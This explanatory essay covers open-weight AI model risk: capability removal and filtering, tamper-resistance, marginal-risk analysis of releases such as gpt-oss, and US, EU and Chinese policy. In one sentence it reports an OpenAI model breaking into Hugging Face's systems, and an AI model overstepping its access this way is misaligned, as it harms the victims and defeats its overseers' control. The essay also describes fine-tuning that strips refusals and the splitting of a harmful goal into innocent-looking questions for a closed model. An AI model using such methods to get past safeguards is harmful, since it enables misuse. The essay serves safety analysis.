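In November 2026, Proud and Fram, two researchers at the AI company Reflection, reported tests of existing removal methods in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*. A method had to remove the chosen ability, withstand tampering and leave neighbouring skills intact. None did all three when tested on harmless facts and programming skills in models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters.

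Facts often survived in a form that direct questions didn't reveal. One pair of altered models refused all 159 geography questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. But when the researchers asked about possible answers one at a time, and the right one was among them, the models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. The possible answers came from a much smaller model, however, and an attacker would have gained nothing in this test by using the altered models to choose among them. Over all 159 questions, the altered models were right 83.7% of the time, while the small model's most common suggestion was right 85.2% of the time.

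Skills were harder to remove cleanly. The researchers tried to remove a model's ability to program in Perl while keeping its Python and Bash. When they edited every layer, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which left almost no time to stop at the right point. In three of five further runs, the model lost too much of its Bash ability before its Perl ability had dropped far enough. Adding Bash to the material the training was meant to protect didn't help, and all five new runs failed in the same way.

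Editing a single layer did less damage and preserved ability in the other programming languages in all five runs. But each of those models regained at least half of its lost Perl ability from eight examples. Four methods that tried to locate the knowledge first and then delete only that knowledge did not clearly outperform untargeted editing.

A successful edit can partly disappear when the developer saves the model. Developers usually publish weights in a less precise number format than they train in, and rounding can erase small changes. In some of Proud and Fram's runs, the removal looked 2.3 to 7.2 times weaker in the saved copy than in the training copy. Developers should test the exact file they intend to publish.

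Proud and Fram conclude that removing dangerous knowledge after training is not yet enough on its own to support a safety argument for an open model. They studied small models and harmless skills, so removal might work better on real hazards. But the problem they describe arises because dangerous and useful abilities share the same weights, and there is little reason to expect less sharing in larger models.

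### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also leave the knowledge in place and try to make tampering fail. During training, some methods repeatedly simulate attempts to make the model harmful and adjust the weights so that those attempts achieve less. Others tie harmful and useful abilities together, so that training the model for harm also ruins its useful abilities.

The main problem is that these defences perform better in their developers' tests than in independent ones. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside testers have broken even the best methods within several hundred training steps. Models that resist longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, conclude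 that defences remain weak if they suppress harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge in the model.

The same caution applies to the 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models and acknowledge that stronger attacks probably exist. Filtering still has an advantage in principle, because an attacker has to add new knowledge to the model instead of uncovering knowledge it already contains.

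### When something else supplies the missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues also tested their models on 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, with and without the summaries. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. An additional defence, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, stopped them from using the summary. But no defence worked against further training combined with supplied text.

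Suppose a step requires a set of facts *N*. The open model's weights contain the facts *K*, and somebody can place the facts *C* in its prompt. The model lacks something it needs only if

*N* is not contained in *K* ∪ *C*

which means that at least one necessary fact is in neither place. Filtering shrinks *K*, while a search tool or a second model enlarges *C*. Most training text comes from the public internet, so much of what a filter takes out of *K* is available to put back through *C*.

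O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little uplift if its user could have searched for the information anyway. That is a good answer when the user needs one fact from a web page, but a weaker one when the user combines open and closed models. A closed model can also explain a paper, relate it to another and answer follow-up questions, provided that each request looks harmless. The open model then has to combine the answers and do the part that the closed model would refuse.

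Still, the test with the summaries was easy. The researchers wanted questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the summary in hand, so the result shows that filtered models can answer questions from a text they are given, but not that they can find the relevant papers, notice an error in one of them and plan an experiment from the rest. Human experts search for information in their field better than novices do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

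In Liao and colleagues' experiment, the open model split the harmful goal into innocent-looking questions. A model that knew nothing about the subject might ask the wrong questions, and a novice wouldn't notice. An expert could write the questions without the model, but experts need less help anyway. Filtering may therefore hinder novices most, even when the open model is paired with a restricted one.

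A closed model might also make it easier to retrain a filtered open model. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be scarce, but Kaunismaa and colleagues got useful training text by asking a closed model harmless questions. The open models in that study probably already knew a good deal of chemistry, and their gains from training may have depended on that knowledge. Neither group tried the method on a filtered model, so it is not known how well filtering would hold up against it.

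A closed developer could use the same weakness by filtering its model and then attaching a library of sensitive material only for customers it trusts.

### Which abilities a developer can separate

Filtering seems to work best for precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why it worked for biology, while attempts to filter out toxic language have sometimes made models easier to misuse. A model doesn't need specialist knowledge to write an insult, or presumably to write a threatening message or a simple scam.

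Casper and colleagues reach a similar view after comparing the published attempts. Filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but filtering out a narrow topic within a field has worked less well. The method of filtering also matters, since one form had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Even in biology, the line between safe and dangerous knowledge is unclear, because making a vaccine requires some of the same knowledge as making a weapon. Roland and colleagues warn that when abilities overlap this much, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. A cautious developer would have to remove some legitimate biology too.

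Hacking skill is even harder to remove, because finding a flaw in a program draws on general programming skill and is the same task whether the user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their modules, but they trained that module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar papers. A model could do badly on that measure and still be a good programmer. Proud and Fram couldn't reliably remove Perl without damaging Bash, so removing attack skills while keeping defensive ones looks out of reach for now.

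A developer can at least avoid training those skills deliberately. Z.ai could have left out GLM-5.3's dedicated training in finding security flaws. That would probably have made the model less dangerous, although any model that is very good at writing software will find some flaws. So filtering is least promising for hacking, where open models have most clearly become dangerous.

### What developers report

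Casper and colleagues examined what open developers publish about these methods. They read the documentation for the most popular model that each of the ten most-downloaded organisations on Hugging Face released between January and October 2025. Six of the ten mentioned choosing training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a full section, but some of these passages concerned later training rather than the initial training data. None mentioned training against tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after someone had tampered with it.

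Of the image and video models that researchers had linked to deepfakes, only two had documentation that mentioned safety-focused data selection.

Developers may do more than they publish, and the survey predates every model released in 2026. But outsiders learn very little from a brief mention of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no leading developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. Without those details, outsiders would have to attack a model themselves to tell whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or merely declines to share it.

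Companies also have little commercial reason to do this work, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. The developer pays for the filtering and loses some useful data, while most customers would not notice the benefit. The benefit to everyone else depends on what other developers do, because an attacker needs only one unfiltered open model that is good enough at the refused step.

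## Deciding whether to release a model weaker than the frontier

Before publishing an open-weight model, a developer can ask how much it would add to what people can already do. A model weaker than the frontier usually seems to add little, because closed models can do more and other open models can do nearly as much. But developers have mostly tested each model alone, and an attacker may combine an open model with a closed one. Taking the closed model into account makes some weak releases look riskier and some strong ones less risky.

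### Marginal-risk analysis

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what society already faces from closed models and older technology such as web search. The analysis takes one kind of misuse at a time, and the paper works through two examples.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
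|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to state teams, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | People already use image editors and face-swapping programs |
| Existing defences | Defenders scan their own software, layer their security and pay for reports of flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
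| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with open models | Open models let non-experts make images of a chosen person, and have already caused harm |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Nobody can withdraw the basic models, but authorities can act against specialised versions and the sharing of images |
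| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them | Misuse of existing models continues even if future ones are safer |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for finding flaws and considerable for sexual images.

The low estimate is now out of date, because GLM-5.3 finds flaws about as well as Claude Mythos 5, according to Z.ai's own scores. The method is still sound, because its last step recorded the assumption to recheck, that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. The best closed models are still ahead, but only by months, and not every defender can access them.

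Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that only one covered all six. The dangers described in the other studies could still be real, but those studies alone couldn't show that open models had made them worse.

The US government reached a similar view that year. NTIA (2024), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, recommended monitoring the risks of open models but not restricting the ones then available. It found too little evidence about marginal risk to justify restrictions, but wanted to keep the option of restricting some future models. It also warned that evidence for a restriction might appear only after models with the dangerous ability already existed. A restriction can't undo the release of any that are open.

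Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk wouldn't be enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method doesn't account for the benefits of releasing the model or the downsides of holding it back. It also covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody has thought of.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and its tests of the model are among the most thorough that a developer has published for an open-weight model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested whether attackers could train the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. For biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

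In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI retrained the company's own model, gpt-oss, as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to 0% and left its general abilities intact. Then they trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 problems from hacking competitions.

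They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High in both fields. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On other tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

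gpt-oss clearly beat other open models on only one of the four tests, which covered things going wrong in laboratory procedures that experts had written down from their own work and that weren't available online. On the other three, it was level with its best open rival or slightly ahead. The comparison favored gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues retrained it but not its rivals. Retraining would probably have raised the rivals' scores too, so gpt-oss added less than the figures suggest.

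The extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability. Every version scored below o3, and no model succeeded in simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of the professional-level competition problems. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

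OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released it. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) described the net new harm as "limited" in the conference version of the work.

An outside review supports the method more than the conclusion. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, whereas METR counted eight as implemented and one, which asked for clear criteria for High, as partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but shared neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored close to o3, but not how far either model was from those thresholds. METR also worked under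 a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed one passage at OpenAI's request, but says that its conclusions didn't change.

For the review, OpenAI didn't ask METR to consider that an organisation with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up, might retrain the model heavily and then publish the result. This matters for mixed pipelines because attackers could download that model even if the company had no bad intentions.

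### Testing the model with its partner

Let *H*(*A*) be the number of harmful projects that attackers can complete with a set of models *A*. If *O* is the set of open models already published, *C* the closed models that attackers can use, and *m* the new open model, then the marginal risk of releasing *m* is

*H*(*O* ∪ *C* ∪ {*m*}) − *H*(*O* ∪ *C*)

A test of the new model alone measures *H*({*m*}), and developers usually compare this with the same figure for the best existing open model. That comparison leaves out the closed models, *C*, which Kapoor and colleagues' definition of marginal risk includes in the baseline. Marginal-risk analysis therefore still applies to mixed pipelines, but developers need to apply it more carefully.

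The example of the 100 projects shows how much *C* can matter. An open model at level *k* completes *k*² projects alone, and 10*k* when a closed model does every harmless-looking step. Suppose a release raises the best open model by one level.

| Change in *k* | Projects added for the open model alone | Projects added for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 to 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 to 6 | 11 | 10 |
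| 8 to 9 | 17 | 10 |

When *k* rises from 2 to 3, testing the open model alone shows only half of what attackers gain. It misses seven projects in which the open model can now do the harmful step but not the harmless-looking one, and it counts two projects that the pair could already do. The second error is larger at the top of the scale. Of the 17 projects that the open model gains when *k* rises from 8 to 9, eight were already possible with a closed model's help. Separate testing therefore makes weaker releases look safer than they are and stronger ones look more dangerous. Attackers' constant gain of 10 projects per step comes from the example's even spread of difficulties, which real projects surely don't share.

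OpenAI considered task splitting only when it chose what to compare gpt-oss with. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most that an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or dividing up harmful requests. They did not test gpt-oss and o3 together, but if o3 is at least as good as gpt-oss at every step, the pair can't do more than o3 could without refusals. Since o3 was below High, the pair probably was too.

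This reassurance doesn't extend to combining gpt-oss with stronger closed models. OpenAI was already treating another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology when it released gpt-oss. The comparison also assumes that attackers can use all of o3's capabilities, in which case a slightly weaker open model adds almost nothing. Real attackers get less from a closed model, so adding an open one may help them more.

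An attacker who combines open and closed models needs the open model only for steps the closed one refuses, so it also matters which tests gpt-oss did well on. Most of the four biology tests asked harmless questions about relevant skills, and gpt-oss as released refused a substantial share of the questions on only one. On that test, the retrained version was level with all three of the other open models, within the margin of error. Its clear lead was in laboratory troubleshooting, where an attacker could perhaps have used a closed model anyway. This suggests that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already do in biology by combining models, although one test with an automated grader isn't enough to establish that.

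o3 refused only 0.7% of the hacking test problems, so an attacker had little need to pair it with an open-weight model. The need is greater now because the standard release of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced security work. OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss looks reasonable given the closed models it could be paired with in the summer of 2025, but nobody could have tested it then with the closed models of 2026.

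### Price, size and ease of use

Most new open models are no better than the best existing one at any refused step, and in the example releasing such a model adds no projects. But *k* describes only what a model can do, and a model can also add risk by being cheaper, smaller or easier to use.

AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models. DeepSeek's model got less far in these attacks, but an attacker could make 38 attempts with it for the price of one with GLM-5.2. The extra attempts could help the attacker more than extra ability would on a step that the cheaper model sometimes gets right and where failures have no consequences.

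Size matters because many people can't run the largest open models privately. Suppose the best model that fits on someone's laptop is at level 2, while much larger open models have reached level 6. A new small model at level 3 doesn't change *k* as a developer would normally measure it, but it makes ten more projects possible for the laptop's owner. The closed model runs on its provider's servers, so only the model that does the refused step has to fit on the laptop. A developer of small models should therefore compare a new one with others that run on the same hardware, as well as with the best open model.

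### Small steps and other developers' releases

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each increase seems acceptable. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about their own method and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the increase from each release.

In the example, suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than ten projects for the pair. Six releases could then take *k* from 2 to 8 without breaking the rule, and the pair would go from 20 projects to 80. The rule fails because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

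A fixed baseline, like the one Anthropic uses for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, would show this, but it can overstate the effect of a later release. If the best open model is already at level 8, a second model at level 8 still appears to add 60 projects compared with the original level 2, although withholding it would prevent none of them. The moving baseline is better for judging what a single release changes. Somebody also has to keep the running total, and a government is better placed to do that than a developer who sees only its own models.

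A common argument against withholding a model is that it changes little if others release theirs anyway. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe that one company can consider a model too dangerous to publish while another releases a comparable one with minimal evaluation. Suppose a release would add ten misuse projects, but there is an 80% chance that a rival is about to publish an equally good model. Withholding the model then prevents only two projects on average.

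Someone can support releasing a model while expecting the release to cause deaths. *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, a post about gpt-oss, estimates that releasing the model would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism, on average across all possible outcomes. The estimate would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer, or if all the others were at least as careful. Even so, the post judges that the release would reduce deaths over the longer term. These are one commentator's guesses, and nobody could check them against the record.

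The argument that other developers will publish similar models anyway is weaker when every developer uses it. If five companies each publish because the other four probably will, all five models come out, even if none of the companies would have published alone. The argument is also weak for the developer of the best open model, since nobody else has published an equal. GLM-5.3 was the leading open model for hacking, so if Z.ai had withheld the weights, attackers would have had to wait for another developer to catch up.

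Delaying a release even briefly can be useful. Open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, so three more months would have let them fix many more. In biology, new defences usually take much longer, so a short delay would achieve less.

### Staged release and repeated testing

A developer can release a model in stages, giving access to progressively larger groups before deciding whether to publish the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that this can reveal faults before the model is widely available. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers open a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so all the useful stages come before it.

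The early stages are also the time to test the model by removing its refusals, pairing it with the best closed models available and comparing the results with those of existing open models. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) wants developers to specify the attacker before such a test, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, money and time. For a mixed pipeline, developers would also have to specify which closed models the attacker can use. Without this description, a test might combine a novice's knowledge with a government's budget, and nobody would know which attackers the result applied to.

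A staged release has limits, though. Few attackers would reveal their plans while the developer can still watch them, since they can wait for the weights. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but cannot show it is safe. Because developers lose control of an open model after release, Tse and colleagues conclude that they should act on signs of danger at a lower level of ability than developers of closed models, who can rely on monitoring and restricted access. The framework applies this to models near the frontier in a risky field, although a weaker model can still add ten projects to a pair.

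Even a good pre-release test goes out of date when a better closed model appears. Suppose the closed model can do harmless-looking steps only up to difficulty *c*, and the open model's level *k* is lower. The pair then completes *c* × *k* projects. With an open model at level 4, the pair completes 24 projects if *c* is 6, 32 if *c* is 8, and 40 if *c* is 10.

Retesting the open model after each new closed release would detect the increase. The open model's developer couldn't recall the weights, but the closed model's developer could test its own model with the best unrestricted open ones before launch, then restrict some harmless-looking requests or give defenders early access. For each step its model refuses, it mainly needs to find the open model that does that step best, and separately check models that run on ordinary computers, so it needn't test every pair. Kaunismaa and colleagues'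 experiments suggest that it should also test open models trained on the new model's answers, which would cost more.

### The arguments for and against open release

Lambert and Xu (2026) argue in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that open models continue the tradition of free software, which has served education, innovation and competition for decades. Students learned from it, founders built companies on it, and Linux broke the hold of Windows. Lambert and Xu see open models as now the only counterweight to a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and they expect restrictions to hurt American start-ups and push other countries towards Chinese models. They also think openness improves security, because more people can inspect a model and fix its faults, and companies can run it without sending data elsewhere. They accept that open models near the frontier deserve monitoring.

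Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that open-weight models are useful for defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into the company's systems. According to The Next Web, Delangue says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

Much of the industry agrees. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, issued a joint statement in July. The signatories grant that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can control them after release or easily trace modified copies. But they oppose premature restrictions, and argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. By 3 August the statement had more than 270 signatories, according to EconoTimes' *Technology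 Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance followed with a similar appeal in December.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers Delangue's claim overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He objects that attackers can adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't, so giving both the same model helps the gang first. Papadatos also warns that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". An open model a few months behind the best closed one can be more dangerous because nothing restrains its use.

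Anthropic used to worry mainly about other companies copying its models, but it now names safety as its main concern about open weights, according to The Next Web. In its September analysis of GLM-5.3, Anthropic argues that open weights raise safety concerns about hacking.

The two sides disagree less about most open models than these arguments suggest. Schools, start-ups and hospitals benefit from models at many levels of ability, whereas the extra danger comes from the few releases that make a refused step possible, cheaper or easier to run privately. A government could examine those few closely and leave the rest alone. Defensive uses are harder to separate from attacks, because a model that is better at finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Delangue's argument is therefore strongest for hacking and weak for biology, where running the same model as the attacker doesn't protect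 anyone from infection.

Some supporters of openness would reject even a narrow restriction. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that keeping open models permanently behind closed ones would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, a condition it calls "digital feudalism". It recommends openness by default, with restrictions only where there is confident evidence of a risk that nobody can reduce more cheaply. But it accepts that governments could require outside testing and a documented decision before a frontier release. Papadatos would presumably welcome both requirements, which could include a test with closed partners.

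Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US to make safer open models a national priority, since most of the capable open models are Chinese. Better American models could give honest users a safer choice and encourage higher standards. But attackers can keep using the least safe model available, so in the formula, adding a model to *O* never lowers *H*.

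### Rules in the US, the EU and China

No US federal rule appears to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's reporting requirements for advanced models in January 2025. The government now has a voluntary review for new frontier models, but Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that it exempts open-weight models made by American companies. The White House had no plans to publish the details. California requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks, but this requirement does not prevent a release.

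The federal government has been tougher on closed models than on open-weight ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a June order that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the US. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. The order worked because Anthropic controlled access, and no developer could obey a similar order for weights people had already downloaded.

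A licensing system for open releases might also conflict with the US Constitution. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any such system.

The EU's AI Act covers open and closed models, with partial exemptions for open ones. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code advises all developers of general-purpose models to put core safety measures in place before release. Because open models are difficult to monitor after release, the code emphasises early safeguards, documentation and warnings to the companies that build on a model. AI Frontiers objects that exemptions for cheaper or smaller models stop near the frontier, and that open models have already passed the EU's threshold.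 A threshold based on a model's size or training cost would also miss a small model that is good at one step a more restricted model refuses.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Stanford researcher Graham Webster told reporters that Chinese rules focus on political content and social stability more than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI. Tse and colleagues write that TC260, a national standards body, recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security.

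None of these rules appears to require a developer to test an open model together with closed ones. The simplest way to add such a test would be through the documentation that California and the EU already ask for. A developer would state which closed models it had paired with its own, which refused steps it had tested, and how the results compared with those of the best open model already available.
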